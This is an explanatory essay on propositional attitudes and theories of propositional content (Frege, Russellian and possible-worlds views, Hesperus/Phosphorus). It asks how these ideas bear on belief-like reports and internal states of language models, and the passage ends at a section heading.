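# Propositional Content and the Beliefs That Language Models Report

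## What is a propositional attitude, and how can two believers share one?

A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting, fearing or supposing, which a thinker has toward a proposition. A proposition is what a speaker says with a declarative sentence. It is true or false, and more than one person can believe it. Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude. On the usual account, Ann's belief that lead is poisonous consists of an attitude (believing) and a content (the proposition that lead is poisonous). Ben can have a belief with the same content, even if he would put it in other words.

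Philosophers developed this account for people, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce sentences of the same form. When a user asks about old water pipes, a model may reply "I believe that lead is poisonous", which has the grammar of a report about a believer and a proposition. Whether it is such a report depends on how much of the human account applies to language models.

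### Sentence, utterance, proposition, attitude

"Lead is poisonous" is an English sentence, which anyone can write or speak any number of times. An utterance is one use of a sentence at a particular time and place. If Ann says "Lead is poisonous" at breakfast and again to a plumber at noon, she makes two utterances of one sentence. When Ben, in Vienna, tells his landlord "Blei ist giftig", he makes a third utterance, using a second sentence. Ann and Ben have still said the same thing about lead, and what they both said is a proposition. They both believe it, and the landlord, who would have to pay for new pipes, fears it.

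Different sentences can express the same proposition, and one sentence can also express different propositions in different places. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions*, Smith looks out of a London window and believes that it is raining. Ramirez wakes in Madrid, relies on yesterday's forecast and also believes that it is raining, though it is sunny there. Smith's belief is true and Ramirez's is false, so they cannot believe the same proposition, even though both would say "It is raining".

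The encyclopedia entry stipulates that propositions are whatever people can share as the objects of their attitudes and whatever is true or false in the first instance. This definition excludes utterances and single episodes of thinking, because people can't share them, and it excludes events and facts, because a fact can't be false. It leaves open what propositions are made of. The "object" of a belief in this sense is what someone believes, not what the belief is about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Propositions*, a belief that Ford pardoned Nixon is about Ford and Nixon, not about a proposition. Likewise, Ann's belief is about lead.

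Attitude and content vary independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out that one person may fear or intend what another doubts or hopes. To work out what would follow for the town's water, a chemist can suppose that lead is poisonous without yet having a view on whether it is. One person also has many attitudes at once. For example, Ann believes that lead is poisonous, suspects that her pipes are lead, wants someone to replace them and fears the bill. Belief also comes in degrees. Someone who thinks there is a one in four chance of rain has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.25 in the proposition that it will rain.

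The German logician Gottlob Frege (1918) showed in *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought") that a person can have a content in mind without accepting it. Compare the question "Is lead poisonous?" with the statement "Lead is poisonous". Both contain the same thought, which is Frege's word for a proposition, but only the statement presents it as true. Frege therefore distinguished grasping a thought, which he called thinking, from acknowledging its truth, which is judging, and from making that judgment known, which is asserting. Someone who asks the question has grasped the thought but may never judge it to be true. Frege added the case of an actor on stage, who utters declarative sentences without asserting anything, and who isn't lying even when he speaks a line he is convinced is false. A declarative sentence is thus weak evidence of an assertion until one knows what the speaker is doing with it,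 and this is also true of a chatbot that a user has asked to play a character.

### The relational analysis of belief reports

"Ann believes that lead is poisonous" seems to have the same structure as "Ann owns the house on the corner", with a verb that relates Ann to something. The relational analysis accepts this apparent structure as the real one. On this analysis, a report of the form "A believes that p" is true if and only if A stands in the relation of believing to the proposition that the clause "that p" designates, which can be written *Bel*(A, *p*). Reports with "fears" or "hopes" work the same way with a different relation. Bronzo (2019), in *Truth-Bearers in Frege and the Tractatus*, finds the analysis already in Frege, who treated the that-clause as a name for a thought. If both "Ann" and "that lead is poisonous" name objects, the verb between them can only stand for a two-place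 relation.

What recommends the analysis is that it makes some obviously good inferences come out valid by their form alone. From "Ann believes that lead is poisonous" and "Ben believes that lead is poisonous" it follows that there is something they both believe:

*Bel*(Ann, *p*), *Bel*(Ben, *p*), therefore there is an *x* such that *Bel*(Ann, *x*) and *Bel*(Ben, *x*).

The step is no more mysterious than the one *Propositional Attitude Predicates and That Clauses* compares it to. If Dave loves Laura and Gabriel likes Laura, then there is somebody whom Dave loves and Gabriel likes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that involves both speech and belief. If Charles believes whatever Thomas says, and Thomas said that cats purr, then Charles believes that cats purr. For this inference to be valid, the things people say must be things they can also believe. An account on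 which saying relates people to sentences, and believing relates them to private mental items, would have to explain the inference in some other way.

If "that p" designates a proposition, then "the proposition that p" should be able to replace it, but often it can't. "I imagine that it will snow" may be true while "I imagine the proposition that it will snow" is false, or at least means something else. "I insist the proposition that it will snow" isn't English. A landlord who fears that lead is poisonous is afraid of a fact about lead, and it would be odd for him to be afraid of a proposition. The philosopher Jeffrey King attributes these failures to syntax, because "insist" doesn't take a noun phrase at all, and "imagine" and "fear" change their meaning when they take one. Others reject the view that an attitude is a two-place relation between a person and a proposition. Bertrand Russell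 proposed in 1912 that when Othello judges that Desdemona loves Cassio, Othello stands in a many-place relation to Desdemona, loving and Cassio, and no proposition is involved. He did so partly because he disliked the idea that the world contains false propositions.

The difficulty affects belief less than other attitudes. From "Ann believes that lead is poisonous" we can infer "Ann believes the proposition that lead is poisonous", and the same inference works for "assert" and "deny". But it doesn't work as well for verbs close in meaning to "believe", such as "hold" and "suspect", so the grammar of "believe" can't settle what kind of state belief is. The relational analysis is best taken as a good account of what belief reports commit us to, but the nature of what the believer is related to is still open to debate.

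### Why the content has to be shareable

If thoughts belonged to their thinkers as pains do, two people could never share one. Frege pointed out that there would then be no single Pythagorean theorem, only mine and yours, and I could accept mine while you rejected yours without our contradicting each other. People could not work together on a common science. An argument about truth would be like a quarrel over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine in which each person means the note in his own pocket.

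This is an argument from disagreement, and I think it is stronger than the more familiar argument from agreement.

When the landlord denies what Ann believes, there must be one thing that she accepts and he rejects, or they are not in conflict. This disagreement can't be explained by saying that each person has a private belief and the two happen to match, which is how an observer could explain agreement between Ann and Ben.

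Communication also depends on content that two people can share. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, Bill says "I am happy" and Lois believes him. Intuitively, there is something that Bill said and Lois now believes, but she wouldn't express it in his words, because if she said "I am happy" she would be talking about herself. Frege noticed the same about time. Someone who said something yesterday using the word "today" must use "yesterday" to express the same thought now.

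Most people find it easiest to see that two sentences express the same proposition when one translates the other, as with "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss". Frege thought that the more rigorous a piece of scientific writing was, the more easily it would translate, because it contained little besides thoughts, whereas much of a poem's value lies in tone and rhythm. He also held that many changes of wording within one language leave the thought the same, such as swapping one German word for a horse (*Pferd*, *Ross*, *Gaul* or *Mähre*) for another, turning an active sentence into a passive one, or replacing "but" with "and". Theories of propositions differ on how far such changes can go before the proposition changes too.

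Frege explained all this with one picture, which Bronzo spells out. Thinking a thought is like picking up a stone. One person can pick up the same stone twice, two people can pick it up in turn, and it has its weight whether or not anyone picks it up. Similarly, one person can think the same thought on several occasions, others can think it too, and it can be true even if nobody thinks it. Frege concluded that thoughts belong to a "third realm", neither physical nor mental. This conclusion goes well beyond what the argument from disagreement establishes. Several recent philosophers build propositions out of acts of thinking and speaking, and some readers of Frege think he meant the third realm only to restate the facts about sharing, not to explain them.

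### Same belief, or similar enough?

Someone can accept everything ordinary people say about shared beliefs and still deny that there is a shared thing. Two red tomatoes have something in common, but it doesn't follow that each is related to a further entity, redness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports this as the typical reply to anyone who infers that two sentences share a proposition because they are synonymous. Extended to belief, the reply gives a rival account on which Ann and Ben believe the same thing when their states of mind are similar enough for the purpose at hand. If the purpose is to keep children away from old paint, a six-year-old who thinks that lead "makes you ill" shares Ann's belief, but a toxicologist setting a safe dose would want a closer similarity.

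Reports of what many people believe make this account attractive. "Many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics" can be true even if one of them knows Smith as a neighbour and another knows him only as a name on a paper. The speaker can hardly vouch for how each of them thinks of Smith. Followers of Frege, who hold that the way a person thinks of Smith is part of the thought, can respond that each believer only needs to think of him in a way suitably related to the speaker's. But they then have to explain what "suitably related" means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it may be hard to find a middle ground between thinking of Smith in exactly the same way and merely thinking of the same man.

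A difficulty for the similarity account is that similarity, unlike identity, is not transitive. If Ann believes what Ben believes, and Ben believes what Clara denies, then Ann believes what Clara denies. But if sharing a belief only requires similarity, Ann's state may be close enough to Ben's, and Ben's to a third person's, while Ann's and the third person's are too far apart. Anyone who prefers similarity must therefore state the purpose of each comparison and how much difference it tolerates. This may be useful to a scientist comparing a model's answers to two questions, because it makes the standard explicit. However, whether the model has one belief in such a case can't be settled until someone has chosen the standard.

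### Occurrent and dispositional belief

Ann believes that lead is poisonous, even when she is asleep. She isn't thinking about lead then, but if someone woke her and asked, she would say it is poisonous, and she would keep a child from chewing a lead soldier. This is dispositional belief, also called standing belief. When she is actively thinking that lead is poisonous, as she does while talking to the plumber, her belief is occurrent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the difference to that between "Corina runs a six-minute mile", which can be true while Corina is in bed, and "Corina is running a six-minute mile", which can't.

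Someone may sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal and yet repeatedly act and react as if they were not. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes this as an occurrent judgment that diverges from the dispositional belief. On that view, self-report is an imperfect guide to belief even in people, because a sincere statement is good evidence of what the speaker judges at that moment but weaker evidence of what the speaker is disposed to do and infer later.

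### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input, the prompt, is the user's question, usually with the earlier conversation and some instructions from the developer. For every token *t* in its vocabulary, the model computes the probability P(*t* | *x*) that *t* comes next after the prompt *x*. These probabilities add up to 1. After "Is lead poisonous? Answer yes or no", a model might give 0.97 to "Yes" and 0.01 to "No" and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens (the figures are invented).

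A program then samples. It picks one token at random in accordance with the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer *t*₁ … *t*ₙ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(*t*₁ … *t*ₙ | *x*) = P(*t*₁ | *x*) × P(*t*₂ | *x*, *t*₁) × … × P(*t*ₙ | *x*, *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁).

Because of the random choice, the same model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions without having changed, so one "No" in a hundred tries is not evidence that its beliefs have changed.

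The probability a language model assigns to a whole sentence is not its credence, or degree of belief, in the proposition the sentence expresses. "Lead is poisonous", "Lead is toxic" and "Yes, it's a poison" can all express the same proposition, and the probability is divided among them, so each may get a small share however firmly the model's answers favour that proposition. The probability of "Yes" after a yes-or-no question is a better candidate for a credence, but it is still primarily the probability of a word, and treating it as a degree of belief in what the word conveys requires an argument.

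A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights, of which large models have many billions, are set by training and normally stay the same throughout a conversation. The model computes the activations layer by layer from the weights and the text it is given, so they differ from one text to the next. According to the philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a neural network would encode dispositional attitudes in its weights and occurrent ones in its activations. If a model has a standing belief that lead is poisonous, that belief would be in the weights, and its active judgment as it answers the question about pipes would be in the activations. This mapping is useful for locating a model's beliefs if it has any, but it isn't evidence that it does.

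To look at activations, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that they train separately from the model. They collect sentences whose truth they know, run each through the model and record the list of activations *h* at some layer. Then they fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

comes out near 1 for the true sentences and near 0 for the false ones, where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The list *w* picks out a direction in the space of activations. If the probe also sorts new sentences correctly, the activations contain information that separates true from false, at least for sentences of that sort. The model may or may not use that information when it answers, and the probe may have latched onto something that merely tends to accompany truth in the researchers' examples.

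To interpret a model, we need to identify whole propositions, not just the concepts inside it. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to identify the attitude, since a system can represent the same outcome as a goal, as a fact about the world or as a supposition it is reasoning from, with very different results.

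When a chatbot produces the sentence "I believe that lead is poisonous," we can therefore ask whether the model has an attitude at all and, if it does, toward which proposition. Answering one question does not answer the other. The English words show well enough which proposition the sentence expresses, but an actor's lines also express propositions, and the actor need not believe them. Conversely, someone could be persuaded that the model is in a state very like belief and still not know whether its content is that lead is poisonous or only that people generally write that it is.

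## When do two sentences express the same proposition?

On almost any theory, "Lead is poisonous" and "Blei ist giftig" express the same proposition, while "Lead is poisonous" and "Cats purr" express different ones. Philosophers disagree about pairs in between, such as two theorems of arithmetic, or two sentences that differ only in the name they use for a planet. Their answers depend on whether they take a proposition to be a set of circumstances, a structure made up of the things the sentence is about, or a structure made up of ways of thinking about those things.

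### Sets of possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could have been. In some possible worlds Ann's town replaced its lead pipes a century ago, and in others it never laid any. On the possible-worlds theory, the proposition that a sentence *S* expresses is the set of worlds at which *S* is true:

⟦*S*⟧ = {*w* : *S* is true at *w*}.

Two sentences therefore express the same proposition exactly when there is no possible world at which one is true and the other false.

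The philosopher Robert Stalnaker is the theory's best-known defender. In *Inquiry* (1984), he prefers a "pragmatic" approach to mental representation over a "linguistic" one. Roughly, he explains belief by its role in how an agent deals with the world, rather than modeling it on sentences. In *Assertion Revisited*, he explains that to say or think something is to distinguish between possibilities, and to assert something is to propose ruling some of them out. When Ann tells the plumber that her pipes are lead, she proposes that they stop considering worlds in which the pipes are copper, and she proposes the same thing whether she speaks English or German.

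The best argument for the theory is that it separates what someone believes from the words they would use, or from having words at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a cat that rushes in when she hears someone open a can. She seems to believe that food is coming. It is hard to see how her belief could relate her to a sentence, but she can easily be in a state that fits some possible worlds and not others.

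### The problem of necessary truths

If a proposition is the set of possible worlds where it is true, then "Bachelors are unmarried" and "Brothers are male siblings" express the same proposition, because both are true at every world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) points out that the same goes for every truth of mathematics. A five-year-old who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 would therefore also believe that arithmetic is incomplete, a result in logic that she can't understand.

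The problem is worse once belief enters the picture. On an analysis by the logician Jaakko Hintikka, which Tancredi and Sharvit discuss, "*A* believes that *p*" is true when the totality of *A*'s beliefs entails *p*. If *B* is the set of worlds that fit everything *A* believes, the condition is

*B* ⊆ *p*.

When *p* is a necessary truth, *p* is the set of all worlds, and every set of worlds is a subset of it. So everyone believes every necessary truth, whatever else they believe.

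Ordinary beliefs also raise a problem, as Speaks (2007) shows in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*. Suppose that *q* is true at every world where *p* is true. Then *p* and "*p* and *q*" are true at exactly the same worlds, so they are the same proposition, and anyone who believes *p* believes "*p* and *q*". Someone who believes a conjunction presumably believes both halves, so anyone who believes *p* also believes *q*. It follows that people believe every necessary consequence of what they believe. A mathematical falsehood is true at no world, so every proposition is a consequence of it, and anyone who believed it would believe everything. Since nobody believes everything, nobody has ever held a false mathematical belief.

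Stalnaker replies that a belief report doesn't always relate the believer to the proposition that its that-clause ordinarily expresses. "Ben doesn't believe Fermat's last theorem" can be true because Ben doesn't believe that a certain *sentence* is true. The proposition that this sentence is true is contingent, because a sentence's truth depends partly on what its words mean, and they could have meant something else. Ben can therefore fail to believe it even though, like everyone, he believes the one necessary proposition.

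The difficulty is that Ben may understand the sentence. Suppose he believes it means that no whole number raised to a power above two is the sum of two others raised to that power. Since the theorem is a necessary truth, the sentence is true at every world where it has that meaning. Ben's belief about what the sentence means therefore entails that the sentence is true, and by the closure argument he believes that too. Speaks concludes that the reinterpretation does very little to help. It works for people who don't know what the sentence means, but not for the harder cases, where people do understand it.

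A defender can still deny that Ben has a single body of beliefs. If Ben keeps his knowledge of what the words mean in one compartment and his knowledge of arithmetic in another, he may not draw the conclusions that follow from the two together. This allows for failures of reasoning again, but each compartment is still closed under consequence and still contains every mathematical truth.

Another repair is to add impossible worlds, where a thing can both have and lack a property, or two different people can be one. Scott Soames argued in the 1980s that serious difficulties remain even then, because sentences that differ in structure and subject matter can still express the same proposition. Philosophers call a distinction between necessarily equivalent contents hyperintensional (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hyperintensionality*, 2021). Belief seems to be the standard example of why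 such distinctions are needed.

### Structures of objects and properties

On the Russellian theory, a proposition has parts, and its parts are the things and properties the sentence is about. Nathan Salmon and Soames, who developed the best-known modern version, represent the proposition that Scott saw Nathan as

⟨⟨Scott, Nathan⟩, *seeing*⟩,

where the names inside the brackets stand for the two men themselves. The order matters, since Nathan might not have seen Scott. To negate the proposition, one pairs the whole structure with the operation of negation. Two sentences express the same proposition only if they have the same parts in the same arrangement. The bachelor sentence then differs from the brother sentence, since being a bachelor is a part of only one of the propositions, and theorems about different numbers differ for the same reason.

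An argument from names also supports the theory. Saul Kripke observed that when we ask whether "Aristotle was a great philosopher" would have been true had history gone differently, we consider what *that man* would have done, rather than looking for whoever would have fitted some description of Aristotle. David Kaplan held something similar of "I" and "that", and in his picture such a word contributes only the object it refers to to what the speaker says. A set of worlds can't capture this, because "the successor of 1" picks out the number 2 at every world, just as a name for 2 would, even though only the description does so by way of a condition.

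It is hard to say what such a structure is made of. The brackets and commas are only notation, and ⟨⟨Scott⟩, *running*⟩ seems no better suited to be the proposition that Scott runs than ⟨*running*, ⟨Scott⟩⟩. Ordered pairs also don't obviously have truth conditions, since ⟨1, 2⟩ is neither true nor false. Jeffrey King and, later, Soames tried to explain the structure and truth conditions of propositions by what speakers and thinkers do. King takes a proposition to be a fact about how speakers interpret the words and syntax of some language, while Soames takes it to be a type of mental act, such as predicating redness of an apple.

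These repairs matter less for belief than what the theory implies about names. If a name contributes only its bearer, then two names for one object contribute the same thing, which leads to a puzzle Frege raised in 1892.

### Hesperus and Phosphorus

"Hesperus" is a name for Venus as the evening star, visible after sunset, and "Phosphorus" is a name for Venus as the morning star, visible before sunrise. Nobody learns anything from "Hesperus is Hesperus", but "Hesperus is Phosphorus" reports an astronomical discovery, even though both sentences portray Venus in the same way. Gray's *Cognitive Significance* describes the puzzle as how a sentence's referential significance, meaning how it portrays properties as distributed over objects, is related to its cognitive significance.

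Stalnaker's character O'Leary, who takes the evening star and the morning star for two different bodies, makes a good test case. Suppose that he accepts "Hesperus is visible in the evening" and also "Phosphorus is not visible in the evening". Three principles, each plausible alone, now lead to trouble:

- Someone who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses.
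- Swapping two names for one thing doesn't change whether a belief report is true.
- Someone who believes a proposition and its negation at the same time is irrational.

The principle about acceptance implies that O'Leary believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening and that Phosphorus is not. If we replace "Phosphorus" with "Hesperus" in the second report, it follows that he also believes that Hesperus is not visible in the evening. He would then believe a proposition and its negation, which would make him irrational. But O'Leary isn't irrational. He doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus, and he couldn't discover this astronomical fact by checking his reasoning. So at least one of the three principles must be wrong.

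### Frege's answer

Frege denied that names for the same object can always be swapped without changing the thought a sentence expresses. On his theory, a thought consists of senses, and the sense of a name contains a mode of presentation, which is a way of thinking of the object. One mode presents Venus as a light in the evening sky and another as a light before dawn. O'Leary therefore accepts one thought and rejects another, which is why the sentences differ in what they can teach him. This case is Frege's best argument, since his theory explains both the informative identity and the belief reports.

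He also explained why the swap fails. He held that in an opaque context, such as the clause after "believes that", a name refers to its usual sense, not its usual object. Critics object that words should keep their ordinary reference there. In "Jill climbed a hill, and Jack believes she was the first to do so", the word "she" seems to refer to Jill, not to a way of thinking about her. A Fregean can accept this and still explain why the swap fails. In the sentence "Giorgione was so-called because of his size", which the philosopher W. V. Quine discussed, "Giorgione" refers to the painter in the usual way. Replacing it with his other name, "Barbarelli", still makes the sentence false, because "so-called" depends on which name comes before it. "Believes" could similarly depend on senses.

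A theory of fine-grained content also has to say when two senses are the same. According to Sander's *Freges Kriterien der Sinngleichheit* ("Frege's criteria for sameness of sense"), Frege left two tests. Under the psychological test, two sentences have the same sense if no one who understands both could take one to be true and the other false. Under the logical test, which Frege gave in a 1906 letter to Edmund Husserl, they have the same sense if logic alone rules out that one is true and the other false, and showing this doesn't require finding out whether either is true. Without that last condition, unrelated theorems would pass the test, but showing that one theorem can't be false while the other is true requires proving the first, and so finding out that it is true. Sander argues that the logical test was Frege's official one and that the psychological one only illustrated it by appeal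 to ideal thinkers. The choice of test matters for actual thinkers, who sometimes fail to see that two sentences must have the same truth value.

The main difficulty for Fregeans comes from reports that don't seem to describe the believer's way of thinking. Suppose Jane points at the reporter Clark Kent, who is secretly Superman, and says "Lois believes that he is strong". By pointing, Jane presents him as the man in the office, which is not how Lois thinks of the hero she believes to be strong. Yet what Jane says is true on one ordinary use of the sentence. Fregeans can reply, as they did about Bob Smith, that the two ways of thinking need only be suitably related, but that reply is no more precise here.

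### The Russellian and possible-worlds answers

Many Russellians, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Naive Russellians, accept the conclusion that O'Leary believes that Phosphorus is visible in the evening, even though he would deny it. To make this bearable they distinguish what someone believes from how they believe it, a distinction that John Perry introduced. Where *g* is a way of grasping a proposition, it can be written as

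*Bel*(*A*, *p*) if and only if there is some *g* such that *A* believes *p* in way *g*.

O'Leary believes the proposition in the way he associates with "Hesperus" and rejects it in the way he associates with "Phosphorus". On this view, he would be irrational only if he believed a proposition and its negation *in the same way*. His rejecting the "Phosphorus" sentence also doesn't imply that he doesn't believe the proposition. The encyclopedia compares that inference to concluding that Sally didn't walk to school from the fact that she didn't walk there naked.

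Almost everyone thinks that the report about Phosphorus is false. Russellians usually explain this by saying that the report is true but misleading. If John never drinks, "John is sober today" is true, but a hearer will take it to suggest that John is sometimes drunk. Similarly, a hearer will take the report to suggest that O'Leary would accept the "Phosphorus" sentence.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. A speaker who says that John is sober today can, on reflection, distinguish the literal statement from the hint. Ordinary speakers who call the Phosphorus report false see no such difference, and there is little reason to think they ever did. Such reports also lead to bad predictions. Someone who hears that Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong would expect her to ask him to move the heavy boxes in her office, but she never does. Russellians can answer that the expectation comes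 from the misleading suggestion, but this answer relies on the account of suggestion that was already in doubt.

Stephen Schiffer's objection is harder to answer because it concerns the people who describe O'Leary, not O'Leary himself. Astronomers who know that Hesperus is Phosphorus will still say that O'Leary believes that Hesperus is visible in the evening and doesn't believe that Phosphorus is. On the Russellian theory, they contradict themselves. O'Leary could be excused because he had two unconnected ways of thinking of Venus, but the astronomers have connected theirs, so the theory would seem to make them irrational when they are not. Salmon and David Braun have both replied to Schiffer, but his objection shows how much Russellians have to explain away.

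Stalnaker agrees with the Russellians that names refer directly, so for him "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in every possible world and rules out no possibilities. He therefore has to explain how Daniels, a character in his example, can inform O'Leary by saying it. He starts from the fact that what an utterance expresses depends on how the world is. In another of his examples, a policeman tells a driver to wear his glasses. The driver says "I've got contacts", and the policeman replies that he doesn't care who the driver knows. If the world were as the policeman takes it to be, the driver's words would express a proposition about having influential friends.

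Let *i* be the actual world and *j* a world that fits O'Leary's view, where people use "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" to name two different bodies. The sentence "Hesperus is Phosphorus" as used in *i* expresses the proposition that one planet is identical to itself, which is true at both worlds. As used in *j*, it expresses the proposition that two different bodies are identical, which is true at neither.

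| What the words express | True at *i*? | True at *j*? |
|---|---|---|
| as people use them in *i* | yes | yes |
| as people use them in *j* | no | no |

Daniels wants to rule out *j* and keep *i*. Neither row does this, but the diagonal does. The diagonal is the proposition that is true at a world when what the words express in that world is true there, so it is true at *i* and false at *j*. Stalnaker proposes that hearers reinterpret the utterance as expressing this diagonal proposition. Taken literally, the utterance would break the conversational rule that speakers presume their hearers understand what they say, since O'Leary doesn't know which of the two propositions the words express.

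The diagonal proposition gives the right information without modes of presentation. But the method implies that O'Leary doesn't fully understand two names he uses competently every clear night. It also treats his ignorance as partly about words, though he would say it is about the sky. Stalnaker can answer that the two kinds of ignorance go together here, since *j* differs from *i* in both its astronomy and its language.

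### Putting the variation in the report

All of these answers assume that when two belief reports seem to differ in truth value, either they involve different propositions or the difference is an illusion. Crimmins and Perry (1989) reject this assumption in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*. In their example from Mark Twain, the nobleman Miles Hendon meets Edward Tudor, the prince, who is dressed in rags, and doesn't bow. It seems true to say, with the boy in view, "Miles did not believe that he was of royal blood". It also seems true that Miles believed that Edward Tudor was of royal blood, since everyone believed that of the prince. Crimmins and Perry hold that both reports are true and concern the same Russellian proposition.

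They begin with the mind. A belief, in their sense, is a particular state of one person, which begins and ends as a headache does. It contains *notions*, which are that person's mental stand-ins for things. Miles has an old notion of Edward, which he formed when he heard of the prince's birth, and a new one, which he formed when he saw a mob attack a boy in rags. Other people can't have his notions, but they can believe the same propositions. A report that *A* believes that *p* is then true when there is a belief *b* such that

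*A* has *b*, the content of *b* is *p*, and *b* contains the notions *n*₁ … *n*ₖ in the right places.

No word in the belief report stands for the notions. Crimmins and Perry call them unarticulated constituents and compare them to the place in "It's raining", which speakers usually leave out. Changing the wording can change which constituent is meant, even though no word names it. If someone in Palo Alto is on the phone to London, "It's exactly 11 A.M." will be about Palo Alto time and "It's exactly 8 P.M." about London time. Similarly, "he" directs attention to Miles's new notion and "Edward Tudor" to his old one. Kripke's puzzle about a man who knows London under two names suggests that attention can shift even when the wording stays the same.

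The view keeps ordinary judgments about truth and falsity while letting many people share a simple proposition. Critics ask how a sentence can be about something that none of its parts represents. If anything a speaker has in mind could be part of what a sentence means, "2 + 2 = 4" might mean that the speaker is going to the store. Crimmins and Perry raise another problem. Someone who doesn't realise that a man is blind says of him, "He believes that that building is far away". The speaker means to talk about a visual notion that the man doesn't have. It is unclear whether the report is false or expresses no proposition, though the natural reply is "He doesn't believe that".

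Mark Richard tried to get the same results without hidden constituents. On his view, the verb "believes" changes its meaning with context, and a report is true when its that-clause translates one of the believer's thoughts well enough by the standards of the conversation. But a confused speaker can set conflicting standards. If Lois reports the beliefs of Superman and of Clark Kent with a different standard in mind for each, both standards apply to the same man. There may be no translation that satisfies both, in which case even trivial reports about Superman's beliefs are false on Richard's view.

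Bach (2000), in *A Puzzle about Belief Reports*, rejects the relational analysis itself. He denies that when "*A* believes that *p*" is true, *p* has to be one of the things *A* believes. On his view, a that-clause merely describes what someone believes and leaves open exactly how that belief is related to the proposition. "Ann bought something red" can be true whether she bought a scarf or a car, and a that-clause can likewise fit several different beliefs.

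Some everyday reports support him. Schwarz discusses a case from Kyle Blumberg and Harvey Lederman in which Pete believes that every six-year-old can easily learn to play tennis. Pete knows nothing specific about a certain six-year-old girl, but in the right context a speaker can report that he believes that *she* can easily learn it. Blumberg and Lederman suggest that such a report describes what Pete would believe if he had more information. If that is right, Pete may not yet believe the proposition in the that-clause.

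These proposals weaken an inference made throughout the dispute, from a difference in belief reports to a difference in what people believe. If context, hidden notions or loose description can change whether a report is true, O'Leary's case doesn't prove that contents are fine-grained. It doesn't prove that they are coarse either, because a Fregean could also adopt Bach's view of that-clauses.

### Four pairs of sentences

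The table applies the three theories to four pairs of sentences. It covers only what the sentences express, so it leaves out Stalnaker's diagonal propositions, which concern what a speaker might convey by using a sentence.

| Pair | Possible worlds | Russellian | Fregean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Greeks defeated the Persians" / "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks" | Same | Disputed; depends on how closely propositions follow syntax | Same |
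| "A is left of B" / "B is right of A" | Same | Same if there is one relation, different if there are two | Probably the same; different if "left" and "right" have different senses that enter the thought |
| "Hesperus is bright" / "Phosphorus is bright" | Same | Same | Different |
| "2 + 2 = 4" / "There is no greatest natural number" | Same | Different | Different |

The possible-worlds column has the same entry for every pair because the two sentences in each pair are true at exactly the same worlds. For the planet pair, this relies on Stalnaker's view of names.

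In the Russellian column, the answer for the active and passive sentences depends on the version of the theory. King held in 2007 that any difference in syntax makes a difference to the proposition, so the two sentences would express different propositions. In 2018 he set out a version in which sentences with quite different syntax can express the same proposition.

Whether the sentences about left and right express the same proposition depends on what relations are. If being left of something and being right of something are two relations, the propositions have different parts. But there might instead be one relation with two roles, one for the thing on the left and one for the thing on the right, and the sentences merely name the two things in a different order. Ostertag, in *Structured propositions and the logical form of predication*, argues that no ordered sequence can serve as the proposition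 that Brutus stabbed Caesar without a controversial assumption about relations of this kind.

Frege held that an active sentence and its passive form express the same thought. His psychological test suggests the same about the pair with "left" and "right", since anyone who understands both words would surely accept both sentences or neither. But Frege also thought that the parts of a sentence correspond to parts of the thought, and "left" and "right" don't seem to have the same sense. If that correspondence is strict, the two sentences express different thoughts.

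### What an inconsistent answer would show

Suppose an experimenter asks a believer, human or machine, about two sentences and gets "true" for one and "false" for the other. If the sentences express the same proposition, the believer has both accepted and rejected it. If they express different propositions, accepting one and rejecting the other may be a mistake or may be reasonable.

Someone who says that Hesperus is bright and Phosphorus isn't holds contradictory beliefs on the Russellian theory but consistent ones on the Fregean theory. Most Russellians would add that the believer is still rational despite the contradiction. An experimenter who scores the answers as an error has therefore taken a side between the theories, perhaps without noticing. The same is true of the mathematical pair, because failing to see that there is no greatest number contradicts believing that 2 + 2 = 4 only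 on the possible-worlds theory. That consequence is a better reason to doubt the theory than to conclude that the believer is inconsistent.

The planet pair can be more informative if we also ask O'Leary whether he accepts "Hesperus is Phosphorus". If he accepts it, and accepts "Hesperus is bright" but still rejects "Phosphorus is bright", ignorance of astronomy no longer explains his answers, and they are jointly inconsistent on the Fregean theory too. A test with two names should therefore check whether the believer accepts that they name the same thing. Otherwise the tester may mistake a gap in knowledge for a contradiction.

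How we count propositions also affects how we interpret credences. Under the rules of probability, propositions that are true at the same possible worlds have equal probability. Suppose that a language model gives "A is left of B" a probability of 0.9 and "B is right of A" a probability of 0.4, and that these numbers really are its credences. If the two sentences express one proposition, the model has no single degree of belief in it, because it fails to recognise the same content in two forms. If they express two, the model has two credences that should be equal but are not, because it fails to draw an easy inference. A researcher who wants to repair the fault would look in different places in the two cases.

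Pairs of active and passive sentences are a safer choice for testing. Even someone who thinks the two sentences express different propositions will grant that a competent speaker should see at once that they have the same truth value. But different answers to the two sentences don't show which theory of content is true, because misreading one of them could also produce the difference. The principle that links acceptance to belief requires the acceptance to be sincere, reflective and competent, and one answer isn't enough to establish any of these.

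### Why finer content is harder to share

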